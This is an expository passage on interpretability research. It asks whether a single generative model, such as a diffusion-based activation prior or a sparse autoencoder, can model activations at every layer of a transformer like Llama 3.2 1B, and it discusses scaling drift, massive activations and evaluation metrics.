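# Whether one generative model of activations can capture every layer of a transformer

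## What it means to model the activations of a transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind present-day language models. It processes text in a series of steps called layers, then outputs a probability for every word fragment that might come next. Between input and output, the network represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers who want to know how a language model arrives at its output often train a second model on a very large number of these lists to learn what activations normally look like.

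Most models of a transformer's activations cover only one of its layers. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) point out in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* that findings from models trained at different layers are hard to match up. A single model of all the layers would remove that difficulty if it described each layer about as well as a model trained on that layer alone.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

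Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, is a transformer with 16 layers. It first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector. This vector is an ordered list of 2,048 numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions. Each layer then performs two steps, which *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes for a larger model of the same design. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward step processes each position on its own. Each step adds its result to the existing vector. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

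The running vector at each position, to which every layer adds, is the residual stream. In symbols,

$$x_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + u_\ell,$$

where $u_\ell$ is whatever the two steps of layer $\ell$ contribute. An activation, in the sense that matters here, is $x_\ell$: the 2,048 numbers that the transformer holds at one token position after one layer. A document of 1,000 tokens therefore yields 16,000 activations from Llama 3.2 1B, or about 33 million numbers. The transformer that supplies the activations is the source model.

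These additions are the main reason to expect that one model could work for all layers. The vector after layer 8 is the vector after layer 7 plus a correction, so a model that describes one well should at least partly describe the other.

### Learning what is normal, and learning to copy

Suppose a researcher collects a billion activations from one layer. They form a cloud of points in a space of 2,048 dimensions. Most of that space is empty, so a random list of 2,048 numbers will almost never resemble anything the source model produces. A generative model learns the shape of the cloud as a probability distribution $p(x)$, which is high where activations are common and close to zero where the source model produces none. If the training works, new vectors drawn from the generative model will be statistically similar to real activations.

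*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a model, the Generative Latent Prior (GLP), trained on a billion activations from web text. GLP is a diffusion model, a type best known for generating images. During training, the researchers mix a real activation with random noise in a random proportion, and the network learns to predict the direction from the data to the noise. This variant of diffusion training is called flow matching. To generate a new activation, they start from pure noise and take many small steps in the direction opposite to the one the network predicts.

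The main use of GLP so far is to repair edited activations. Researchers can change a language model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, a technique known as steering, but a large vector moves the activation out of the cloud of normal activations and the text degenerates. To repair the activation, researchers add some noise to it and then remove the noise with GLP's diffusion model. This pulls the activation back towards the cloud while keeping most of the intended change. Luo and colleagues report more fluent text at the same steering strength.

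Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, tested repair on steered activations from ESM-2, a transformer that reads protein sequences instead of text. The diffusion model's prediction error was 0.869 on untouched activations, rose to 1.743 under the strongest steering, and fell to 0.944 after one round of repair. This is encouraging, though the same diffusion model was used to repair the activations and to measure the error. The gain also disappeared once they had converted the activations into finished proteins and fed those back into ESM-2, which they attribute to the conversion procedure. The repair step, which moves every vector toward what is common in the training data, also has a bias of its own. Even without steering, it made proteins more hydrophobic, whether or not they started out hydrophobic.

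A second possible use is detecting unusual activations. Luo and colleagues suggest that a high prediction error might flag them, but they did not test this.

Reconstruction is a different task. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) passes an activation through a bottleneck and is trained to reproduce it. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes the version most relevant to what follows. An encoder computes a score for each of many thousands of learned features, or latents. The network keeps the $k$ largest scores (for example, 32) and sets the rest to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the remaining latents' directions. Researchers are mainly interested in the latents rather than the reconstruction, because they hope each latent stands for something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical role.

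An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations accurately, which does not require estimating how common each one is. A network that copied every input unchanged would have no reconstruction error, and it would treat a random vector exactly like a real activation. The SAE's bottleneck prevents this direct copying but does not make the SAE a model of probability. An SAE cannot generate a typical activation on its own because it needs a real one as input.

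In practice the two tools overlap somewhat. Luo and colleagues looked for features inside GLP by testing how well a single internal unit could predict the answer to each of 113 yes-or-no questions about a text. On Llama 3.2 1B, GLP's best units scored 0.84 on average (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), compared with 0.70 for an SAE. Hinjos and Urcelay found a similar lead on proteins. But in the smaller of their two source models, 20 SAE latents together matched GLP's single unit on 94 of the 104 concepts where GLP had scored higher, so the SAE mostly held the same information, spread over more units.

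### Three things that "one model for every layer" can mean

A generative model of a single layer has only one distribution of activations to learn, but a model shared across 16 layers could be trained to learn any of three different distributions, each useful for answering different questions.

The simplest option is to throw the activations of all layers into one pile and discard the labels. A pooled model learns

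$$p(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} p(x \mid \ell),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and each layer supplies equally many activations. It can answer whether a vector would be normal *somewhere* in the source model. It also has to describe every depth with the same parts, which makes it a natural tool for finding features that recur from layer to layer.

A layer-conditioned model receives the layer number as an extra input and learns

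$$p(x \mid \ell).$$

A model of $p(x \mid \ell)$, the distribution of activations at layer $\ell$, can be used to check whether a vector would be normal at a particular layer, such as layer 7. Repairing a steered activation requires this check, since the repaired vector has to suit the layer that processes it next. Averaging $p(x \mid \ell)$ over the layers gives the pooled distribution, and Bayes' rule gives the probability that a given vector came from a given layer, $p(\ell \mid x) = p(x \mid \ell) / \sum_{m} p(x \mid m)$. If that probability is close to 1 for the true layer nearly every time, the layers' distributions hardly overlap.

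A joint model takes the activations that one token has at all layers and treats them as a single object:

$$p(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_L).$$

For Llama 3.2 1B, a token's activations across all layers consist of 16 × 2,048 = 32,768 numbers. A joint model of them can be used to judge whether a token's whole path through the network is plausible, and to predict the activations at layer 8 given those at layer 7. The joint distribution determines the other two distributions, but neither of them contains enough information for these tasks.

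Pooled, layer-conditioned and joint models differ in which altered activations they can detect. If we replace a token's layer-12 activation with its own activation from layer 3, even a perfect pooled model would not detect the change, because the vector is a real activation and the model has no information about its layer. A layer-conditioned model would give it a low probability, as long as the two layers' activations look different. If the replacement instead comes from layer 12 of an unrelated document, the layer-conditioned model would not detect it either. Only a joint model could detect that the vector does not fit the activations at layers 11 and 13.

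Researchers have tried all three. The multi-layer SAE of Lawson and colleagues trains on pooled activations, Luo and colleagues built a layer-conditioned version of GLP, and crosscoders (SAEs whose latents read from and write to several layers) train on joint activations. SAEs and crosscoders do not output probabilities, so for them the formulas describe only their training data. The distinction still matters because a network cannot learn a relation between layers that its training examples never contain.

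### Three ways to score the result

The **Fréchet distance** (FD) compares a set of generated activations with a set of real ones. As Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, explain, one computes the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of each set (the covariance records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together), and then

$$\mathrm{FD} = \lVert \mu_g - \mu_r \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_g + \mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_r - 2\,\mathrm{Tr}\sqrt{\Sigma_g\,\Sigma_r},$$

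with $r$ for real and $g$ for generated. Lower is closer. The raw number means little without a baseline, because even two samples of real activations differ by chance. Luo and colleagues measured this floor at 0.22 for Llama 3.2 1B and 2.60 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Their best GLP for the small model scored 0.53 and their GLP for the large one scored 5.93, which looks more than ten times worse. Divide each by its floor, as Hinjos and Urcelay do with their own results, and the ratios are 2.4 and 2.3.

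FD depends only on means and covariances. *FLD+* (2024) shows that a single round Gaussian and a mixture of four Gaussians with the same overall mean and covariance have an FD of zero, even though the two distributions are plainly different. This is a particular problem for shared models, because activations pooled from 16 layers are themselves a mixture. One broad Gaussian with the right mean and covariance would get a perfect FD against the whole pool, even if many of its samples fell in the gaps between layers. FD for a shared model therefore needs to be computed one layer at a time, and even then a plain Gaussian fitted to the layer would score very well.

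The other weakness is sample size. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, prove that the bias of the usual estimate can grow with $d^2/n$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ the number of samples. They cite an example from *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) in which estimates from 50,000 samples in 2,048 dimensions consistently rank two distributions in the wrong order. Luo and colleagues use the same sample size and number of dimensions for Llama 3.2 1B. The example was constructed to produce this error, so it does not show that their rankings are wrong, but it is a reason to give little weight to small differences.

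The **fraction of variance unexplained** (FVU) scores reconstructions. With $\hat{x}$ for the copy and $\mu$ for the mean activation,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \mu \rVert^2}.$$

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than always predicting the mean. Lawson and colleagues chose FVU over plain squared error because activations differ in size between layers, and squared error would push a shared SAE to concentrate on the layers with the largest vectors. However, if the $\mu$ in the denominator is the mean of all layers pooled, the differences between layers count as variance, and a model that reproduced only each layer's mean would score below 1.

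FVU can also be very low when the copy is poor. In some transformers, a few activations are so large that up to 99.9% of the variance lies along one direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that an SAE can then explain 99.96% of the variance (an FVU of 0.0004) and still miss 33% of what lies outside that direction. A low FVU also doesn't show that the latents are the right ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. One common design reached an FVU of about 0.33, normally considered decent, but recovered only three of the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found cases where an SAE that can use only a few latents at a time copies its input better with muddled features than with the correct ones.

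**Delta LM loss** measures damage to the source model. Researchers replace the activations at a layer with their reconstructions, let the remaining layers run, and record how much worse the source model becomes at predicting the next token:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{LM}} = \mathrm{loss}(\hat{x}) - \mathrm{loss}(x).$$

The measure picks up errors that are small in size but matter to the computation, so it can disagree sharply with FVU. Lawson and colleagues' multi-layer SAE for Gemma 2 2B has a lower FVU than their SAE for Llama 3.2 3B (0.210 against 0.299) but raises the loss by more (1.483 against 0.347).

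Some papers instead report the share of loss recovered, using as a baseline the source model with all its activations set to zero. That baseline predicts so poorly that almost any reconstruction scores well against it. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, with 16 million latents, recovers 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this measure, but the resulting predictions are only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

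Delta LM loss ignores any error that does not affect next-token prediction on the test text, and a model that copied its input exactly would score zero. This complicates comparisons between diffusion models and SAEs. GLP is not designed to reconstruct its input, so Luo and colleagues mix each activation with an equal share of noise and use GLP to remove the noise. With less noise, the score would approach zero simply because the input would already be close to the original activation. The score therefore depends partly on the noise level, which has no exact counterpart in an SAE. Scores from different layers are not strictly comparable either. In Llama 3.2 1B, an error introduced after layer 2 passes through 14 more layers, which may amplify it or cancel it, while an error introduced after layer 15 passes through only one.

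## How activations differ from layer to layer, and why that makes sharing hard

Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so activations at neighbouring layers should resemble each other. But over many layers the vectors grow longer, their average shifts, a few coordinates become enormous and later shrink again, and information that lay along one direction may end up along another. Lawson and colleagues call this representation drift and consider it a significant obstacle to finding meaningful features with SAEs. Researchers can remove part of the drift by rescaling each layer or giving it its own linear map, but a shared model has to use some of its capacity to handle the rest.

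### Activations grow longer with depth

An activation's length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) ran dozens of prompts through GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model. Between layers 5 and 41, the length grew by about 4.5% per layer, which compounds to a factor of 4.9. Most of the other models they plotted also had long stretches of exponential growth, although the length decreased in some models from the research group EleutherAI.

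Their favoured explanation starts from a rescaling that transformers apply before every attention and feed-forward step. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the version that Llama models use as

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert},$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates. Each step therefore receives the direction of the vector but not its length. To erase old information, a step would have to add its exact opposite at a length it has no direct access to. It is easier to write new information at a slightly larger scale, so that the old information matters less and less. Heimersheim and Turner present this as a guess about why the growth is useful. They have better evidence about where it comes from: when they fed random vectors of constant size into the feed-forward steps of layers 30 to 43, the outputs still grew at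 the observed rate, so at least part of the growth is built into the weights.

Newer measurements vary widely. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) covers GPT-2 small and the more recent Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B-Base. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of arithmetic in language models, reports growth across five layers of three other models. The last column below gives the square of the growth, for reasons shown in the next example.

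| Source model | Growth in length | Square of the growth | Measured in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, layers 5 to 41 | 4.9 | 24 | Heimersheim and Turner |
| GPT-2 small | 4.3 | 18 | *Intrinsic Structure* |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.5 | 2.3 | *Intrinsic Structure* |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 4.4 | 19 | *Intrinsic Structure* |
| GPT-J | 3.1 | 9.6 | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* |
| Llama | 8.8 | 77 | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* |
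| Pythia | 3.7 | 14 | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* |

The studies cover different ranges of layers, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. Growth per layer also differs between models. *Intrinsic Structure* reports 7.7% for Gemma-2-2B and 32.6% for Qwen3-8B-Base.

Growth in length matters because most training objectives use squared error. Suppose the activations in two layers have lengths 1 and 10, and a shared model reconstructs both with a relative error of 10%. The errors have lengths 0.1 and 1, so the squared errors are 0.01 and 1, and the second layer accounts for 99% of the loss. Eliminating the first layer's error would reduce the loss only as much as cutting the second layer's squared error by 1%. The model will therefore use nearly all its capacity on the second layer.

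The imbalance is milder in a real network but still large. At GPT2-XL's growth rate, if every layer had the same relative error, the last 9 of the 37 layers from 5 to 41 would make up 57% of the loss.

Training on each layer's own FVU removes the problem, because it divides the squared error by that layer's variance. If the means in the example are zero, the variances are 1 and 100, and each layer contributes 0.01. FVU also better reflects how errors affect the source model. The model's next step rescales its input to a fixed length, so a 10% error has about the same effect on the rescaled input whether the activation had length 1 or 10.

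Differences in scale can still affect training through parts of the objective that lack this correction. Lawson and colleagues trained their multi-layer SAE on FVU but used plain squared error in a small auxiliary term meant to reactivate unused latents. In Pythia-70m, the FVU at the last layer rose as more latents went inactive, which they attribute to the larger scale of the activations there. Diffusion models also need rescaling because a fixed amount of noise would overwhelm an activation with a small norm but barely change one with a large norm.

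### The average activation moves

The activations of one layer do not generally centre on zero. If a layer's activations have length 10 and their mean has length 9, their squared distance from the mean averages only 100 − 81 = 19. Two activations from unrelated texts would then have a cosine similarity of about 0.81 because they share the mean. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Researchers therefore tend to subtract each layer's mean before comparing layers, as Lawson and colleagues do.

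A pooled model also has to learn how the mean activation changes with depth. An SAE has a single constant offset, which cannot match 16 different means, so it has to make up the difference with latents. If it can use only 32 latents at a time, using even one to mark the layer noticeably reduces how many are left for other information. A pooled diffusion model has to place its samples around 16 different centres.

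Subtracting each layer's own mean completely removes the differences in mean between layers, and it takes only one stored vector per layer. But both this correction and dividing by each layer's variance require knowing which layer an activation came from. A pooled model trained on the corrected activations doesn't receive the layer number, but a user needs it to prepare the model's inputs and to convert a generated vector back into an activation of the right size and position.

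### Neighbouring layers are similar, distant ones less so

Activations from different layers can still differ in direction after correcting for length and mean. Their growth in length gives a rough estimate of how much. If a layer's addition is perpendicular to the vector it joins, and the sum is $g$ times as long as the original, then the cosine similarity between the two is $1/g$. GPT2-XL's activations grow by a factor of 1.045 per layer, which gives a similarity of 0.96 between neighbouring layers. But if every addition were perpendicular to everything before it, layers 5 and 41 would have a similarity of only 0.2. A model that treats neighbouring layers as interchangeable would therefore make small errors that add up to a large one over the whole network.

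Real layers should be somewhat more similar than this. Heimersheim and Turner found that uncorrelated additions of the observed size would be far too small to explain the growth, so the additions must partly point along the existing vector. Lawson and colleagues measured the similarity of neighbouring layers directly, on 10 million tokens with the means removed, and found that it increases with model size within the Pythia family. One generative model might therefore be easier to share between the layers of a larger transformer, at least between neighbouring ones.

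Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, compared layers at every distance in 16 models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12b and five sizes of Qwen3.5. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score between 0 and 1 for how far two layers arrange the same texts in the same pattern. From these scores they computed an effective depth. It works out to 1 divided by the average score over all pairs of layers, counting each layer's perfect score with itself. With $s_{ij}$ for the score between layers $i$ and $j$,

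$$D_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i,j} s_{ij}}.$$

The score equals $L$, the number of layers, if the layers have nothing in common and 1 if they are all alike. The models with at least 7 billion parameters scored between 1.15 and 2.30, although they have 32 to 64 layers.

Much of this similarity arises because each layer adds to a running sum, so it is less encouraging for a shared model than it sounds. Gahtan and colleagues prove that even if every layer's addition had nothing in common with the others, the effective depth would be $2L/(L+1)$, always below 2. Models with random weights also score about as low as trained ones. For OLMo-2-1B, which has 16 layers like Llama 3.2 1B, their figures work out to 1.12 after training and 1.18 with random weights. Training does have some effect, since 15 of the 16 models fell 20 to 44% below the theoretical value, which Gahtan and colleagues attribute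 largely to similarity between successive additions.

CKA also ignores rotations, so two layers can score 1 even if every direction has changed between them, and a pooled model would then have to learn two separate distributions. Gahtan and colleagues also averaged the activations over each passage before comparing them, which hides differences between individual tokens. Their result makes it plausible that a model that aligns the layers could share a great deal across them, but it gives little evidence of how a pooled model would do without alignment.

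### A few coordinates become enormous

Some coordinates grow much faster than the vector as a whole. Researchers call these individual coordinates massive activations. In the Llama and Qwen models that Sun and colleagues studied, one or two early steps write these values into the residual stream, the middle layers carry them almost unchanged, and one or more steps near the end add values of the opposite sign that cancel them. In Qwen3 8B, they appear in layer 7 and disappear in layers 35 and 36, the last two.

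Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.2 1B. They gave the model sequences of five random tokens. In the second layer, the feed-forward step wrote values of up to about 400 on the first token and nothing comparable on the others. A single coordinate of that step's input controls whether these massive activations appear. On the first token it averaged about 8.8, while in their worked example all the other coordinates stayed below 2. When they replaced its value with a strongly negative number, the massive activations vanished.

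These values can ruin the correction for scale. Gahtan and colleagues report that in Llama-3.1-8B the length of the first token's activation peaks at layer 2, at 310 times the usual length. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens and the other 999 have activations of length 1. The first token then has a squared length of 96,100, about 99% of the total. Nearly all of the layer's variance comes from that one token, so dividing by the variance shrinks the other 999 activations to almost nothing. FVU can then be very low even when the copy is poor, as in Delisle and Tan's example.

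The simplest remedy is to leave these tokens out of the training data, which probably loses little information. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, once the massive activation has appeared, the affected token's vector keeps nearly the same length through the middle layers and nearly the same direction across layers and inputs. A generative model has little to learn from a vector that hardly changes. But removing only special tokens, such as the marker that opens a text, is not always enough. Massive activations still appeared in Qwen3-4B, which has no such marker, and in Mao and colleagues' Llama sequences, which left it out. It would be safer to exclude the first position, whatever token it holds, and then check for other tokens whose vectors are extremely long.

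Whether this is sufficient depends on how many tokens are affected, and studies disagree about that. Sun and colleagues report massive activations in only a small number of tokens. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) instead finds them in every token's vector in the Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families, with larger values in larger models. Both studies include Qwen 2.5, so a difference in source models cannot fully explain the conflict. Sun and colleagues may be counting extreme values that only a few tokens have, while the 2026 paper counts moderately oversized coordinates that all tokens have. If oversized coordinates occur in every token, excluding the first position won't help, but dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation at each layer would keep them from dominating the loss.

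### The number of dimensions changes

A layer's activations in Llama 3.2 1B have 2,048 coordinates, but the cloud of points they form may have a much lower intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which one can move without leaving the cloud.

This number probably changes with depth. Before the first layer, each vector depends only on its token, so the vectors form a finite set of points, one for each vocabulary entry. Attention then adds information from the context, so the same token produces different vectors in different texts. Lawson and colleagues also expect early layers to represent mainly the token and its position, and later layers to represent more complex properties of the surrounding text.

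The middle layers of the network can look simpler than they are. Gahtan and colleagues cite Queipo-de Llano and others (2026) on "compression valleys", layers in which a text's activations seem to collapse onto a few directions. The cited work traces these valleys to the same mechanism as massive activations on the first token. The arithmetic above shows how this can happen. If one token holds 99% of the squared length, almost all the variance lies along that token's direction, however varied the other tokens are. An estimate of dimension that includes the first token may therefore reflect that token more than the layer as a whole.

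A real difference in dimension is harder to correct than a difference in scale, because rescaling, like any invertible linear map, leaves the number of dimensions unchanged. An SAE with 32 active latents at every layer will reconstruct layers with more independent variation less accurately, even if all the layers have the same variance. A diffusion model has no such limit per activation, but it has a limited number of parameters, and the more complex layers will take up more of them.

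### The same information can lie in a different direction

Suppose the basis changes between layers, so that a source model represents "this text is in French" along one direction at layer 5 and another at layer 12. A pooled SAE would need two latents for this one concept, even if the activations at both layers had the same lengths, mean and intrinsic dimension.

Researchers first ran into it when they tried to read predictions from the middle of a network. The logit lens, introduced in 2020 by the blogger nostalgebraist, applies the source model's final conversion step to an activation from an earlier layer, as if every layer used the final layer's directions. Belrose and others (2023) replaced this with the tuned lens, which first passes the activation through a learned map for its layer. Lawson and colleagues give the map as

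$$x' = x + W_\ell\,x + b_\ell,$$

with a separate matrix $W_\ell$ and offset $b_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$. Training adjusts them until the prediction read from $x'$ is as close as possible to the source model's actual output.

A map of this kind can undo a rotation, a stretch or a shift of the mean, so it can do everything rescaling can and more. It also needs more parameters, since each matrix for Llama 3.2 1B would have 2,048 × 2,048, or about 4.2 million, entries. The tuned lens has a narrower aim than a shared model needs. It is trained for agreement on the next token, so it may not align information that does not affect that prediction. When Lawson and colleagues applied tuned-lens maps before their multi-layer SAE, reconstruction improved but the latents did not clearly become more general.

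It is unclear how much the basis changes in practice. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) found in *Transformer Dynamics* that individual coordinates of the residual stream have strong continuity from layer to layer, even though the transformer's design gives them no special role. The residual sum makes this less surprising, because a coordinate keeps its value until some layer adds to it. Large rotations between neighbouring layers are therefore unlikely, but smaller ones can add up over ten or twenty layers.

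*ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map with an offset, applied to an earlier layer of Gemma-2-9B, explains much of a later layer's variance, but less as the distance between the layers grows. Even the best such map leaves a remainder, which includes the results of nonlinear computation within the layers and information that attention has brought in from other tokens. No map applied to one token's earlier activation can fully supply that information from other tokens. A shared model has to learn the remainder, whatever preprocessing it uses.

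### Where sharing should help most

The middle layers look like the best ones for sharing a model. In Qwen3 8B, massive activations stay roughly constant from layer 8 to layer 34, so they don't distinguish these layers from one another. Each layer's addition also becomes small relative to the activation it is added to. If every layer added a perpendicular vector of the same length, the cosine similarity would be 0.71 between layers 1 and 2, and 0.97 between layers 15 and 16. Additions that grow with depth weaken this effect, but Csordás and others (2025), cited by Gahtan and colleagues, found that the second half of the layers contributes far less than the first in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3.

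The last layer is a likely exception. Its activation is converted directly into token scores, so it only has to represent the next-token prediction. Lawson and colleagues left it out when they compared their multi-layer SAE with single-layer SAEs, because they expected its structure to be different enough to distort the comparison. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* stops before the final layers for a similar reason. Both decisions rest more on expectation than on measurement. However, measurements do show that massive activations are cancelled, at or near the last layer in the models Sun and colleagues studied.

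The first layer of Llama 3.2 1B also differs because it comes before the massive activations appear, and only one attention layer has added context to its activations. Lawson and colleagues noticed that their multi-layer SAE for Llama 3.2 3B has a larger share of latents active only at the first layer than their SAEs for other models. Those latents take up space in the shared dictionary without helping at any other layer.

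## A diffusion model that is told which layer it is modelling

A shared model should handle the differences between layers better if it receives the layer number along with the activation. Luo and colleagues built such a model by making one change to their single-layer GLP. The shared model therefore works in nearly the same way as the single-layer version, and it has to match that version's quality.

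### Collecting and scaling the activations

Luo and colleagues ran Llama 3.2 1B on one billion tokens from FineWeb, a collection of web text, using at most 2,048 from each document. They kept the activations from a layer in the middle of the network, which was layer 7 for this model and layer 15 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

They left out only the marker that opens each document. Massive activations in Llama 3.2 1B appear at the first position, which this marker occupies, so leaving it out probably removes most of them.

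One billion activations of 2,048 numbers each take up about 4 terabytes at two bytes per number. Activations for the same tokens at all 16 layers would take up about 66 terabytes. Luo and colleagues avoid storing them all by using a fixed-size buffer. One process runs the source model and fills the buffer, and another trains GLP on its contents. The buffer is then emptied and refilled.

Each activation is standardised before training by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Without this step, the noise would be on the wrong scale. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate, so a noise vector with 4,096 coordinates has a length of about 64, while an average activation in the larger Llama model has a length of 11.6. In an equal mixture of the two, the noise would have about 30 times the squared length of the activation. After standardisation, the two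 have about the same length.

### Learning to tell data from noise

For each training example, Luo and colleagues take a standardised activation $z_0$, draw a noise vector $\epsilon$ and a noise level $t$ between 0 and 1, and mix them:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon.$$

At $t = 0$ the mixture is the activation itself, and at $t = 1$ it is pure noise. The network receives $z_t$ and $t$, and has to predict the velocity

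$$u = \epsilon - z_0,$$

which is the direction and speed at which the mixture moves as $t$ increases. The training loss is the squared difference between the predicted and true velocity, averaged over the coordinates.

For a single coordinate with $z_0 = 0.8$, $\epsilon = -1.2$ and $t = 0.25$, the mixture is $0.75 \times 0.8 - 0.25 \times 1.2 = 0.3$ and the velocity is $-2$. A network that predicted the velocity exactly could recover the original value, because $z_0 = z_t - t\,u = 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8$. Predicting the velocity is therefore equivalent to estimating the clean activation.

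The network cannot predict the velocity exactly, because many different pairs of activation and noise can give the same mixture. Its squared error is lowest when it predicts the average velocity over all these pairs, weighted by their probability. That average depends on which activations are common, so the network has to learn about the distribution of activations to predict well.

The best prediction also depends on the noise level. When the mixture has a value of 0.3, the best guess for the velocity is about −0.3 if the noise level is near 0, because the mixture is almost all data, and about +0.3 if the noise level is near 1, because it is almost all noise.

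To generate a new activation, Luo and colleagues start from pure noise and repeatedly lower the noise level from $t$ to a slightly smaller $t'$:

$$z_{t'} = z_t + \hat{u}\,(t' - t),$$

where $\hat{u}$ is the network's prediction. At the end they multiply by the standard deviation and add the mean back.

A single step from $t = 1$ to $t = 0$ would produce the mean activation every time, because pure noise contains no information about any particular activation and the best estimate of the clean activation is therefore the mean. With many small steps, each new prediction starts from a mixture that already looks slightly more like some activations than others, and the samples spread out over the whole distribution. Luo and colleagues use 1,000 steps when they measure FD, but about 20 are enough to make generated and real activations hard to tell apart in a plot of the two main directions of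 variation.

To repair a steered activation, Luo and colleagues use the same procedure but start partway through. They mix the activation with an equal share of noise, so that $t = 0.5$, and take 20 steps down to $t = 0$.

### A network without attention

GLP models one token's activation at a time. This means the network needs no attention, but also that it cannot tell whether an activation fits the surrounding text. It consists of a stack of 3 to 24 feed-forward blocks of the same type that Llama uses, called SwiGLU. In outline, each block computes

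$$h \leftarrow h + W_3\Big[\mathrm{SiLU}\big(m(t) \odot W_1 h\big) \odot W_2 h\Big].$$

Here $h$ is the block's input, the three $W$s are learned matrices, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. SiLU is the function $a/(1+e^{-a})$, which is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to $a$ for large positive ones. The first matrix therefore controls how much of each internal unit's value passes through, the second supplies that value, and the third writes the result back to $h$.

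The noise level enters through $m(t)$, a vector with one multiplier for each internal unit. A unit whose multiplier is large at high noise and zero at low noise contributes only when the noise is high. The same matrices can therefore produce different predictions at different noise levels.

Luo and colleagues found in early experiments that the network has to be wide relative to the activations it models. Their GLPs for Llama 3.2 1B have a width of 4,096, twice the length of an activation, and 8,192 internal units per block. The largest has 3.3 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the source model, although it covers only one of that model's layers.

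### How well GLP models a single layer

Luo and colleagues compared 50,000 generated activations with 50,000 real ones at layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. The last column gives each distance divided by the floor.

| Model of layer 7 | Parameters | FD | FD divided by floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE reconstructions | 0.1 billion | 1.99 | 9.0 |
| GLP, 3 blocks | 0.5 billion | 0.68 | 3.1 |
| GLP, 6 blocks | 0.9 billion | 0.61 | 2.8 |
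| GLP, 12 blocks | 1.7 billion | 0.55 | 2.5 |
| GLP, 24 blocks | 3.3 billion | 0.53 | 2.4 |
| Floor (real activations) | – | 0.22 | 1.0 |

GLP's lead is more impressive because it had to produce activations from noise, while the SAE only had to copy real ones. However, FD also penalises SAEs for missing variance, which has little to do with which activations are common. An SAE leaves out part of every activation, so its copies usually vary less than the originals. The gap was also much smaller on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where the SAE scored 6.91 and GLP scored 5.93.

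Larger GLPs did better, but the improvement from 12 to 24 blocks was only 0.02, which is too small to interpret given how unreliable FD is at this sample size. By contrast, Hinjos and Urcelay found that most of the gain on protein models came at 12 to 24 blocks. The best depth for a GLP may therefore depend on the source model.

GLP also degraded the source model less than an SAE did when its outputs replaced the real activations. On 2,048 short web texts, the delta LM loss for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 0.051 with GLP and 0.198 with the SAE. Luo and colleagues suspect that the SAE gives up accuracy to be sparse, which moves its reconstructions further from normal activations. Another possible explanation is that the noise removes less information from each activation than the SAE's bottleneck does. GLP also had 3.4 billion parameters, compared with the SAE's 1 billion.

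Luo and colleagues then applied both to an instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model. The delta LM loss rose to 0.086 for GLP and 0.222 for the SAE. GLP was still clearly better, but its loss rose more than the SAE's (by 0.035 compared with 0.025), so it may be somewhat more sensitive to a change in the distribution of activations.

GLP's lead over SAEs in predicting what a text is about from a single unit is partly due to SAEs being a weak baseline for this test. On Llama 3.2 1B, the SAE scored 0.70, lower than the best single coordinate of the raw activation (0.77) and the best feed-forward unit of the source model (0.79). GLP scored 0.84. When Luo and colleagues used all the units at once, GLP and the raw activations both scored 0.92, so GLP's gain seems to come from concentrating existing information in single units rather than adding new information.

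### The loss falls predictably with compute

Luo and colleagues measured compute as $C = 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training activations. For Llama 3.2 1B, the training loss followed

$$L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1\,C^{-0.169}.$$

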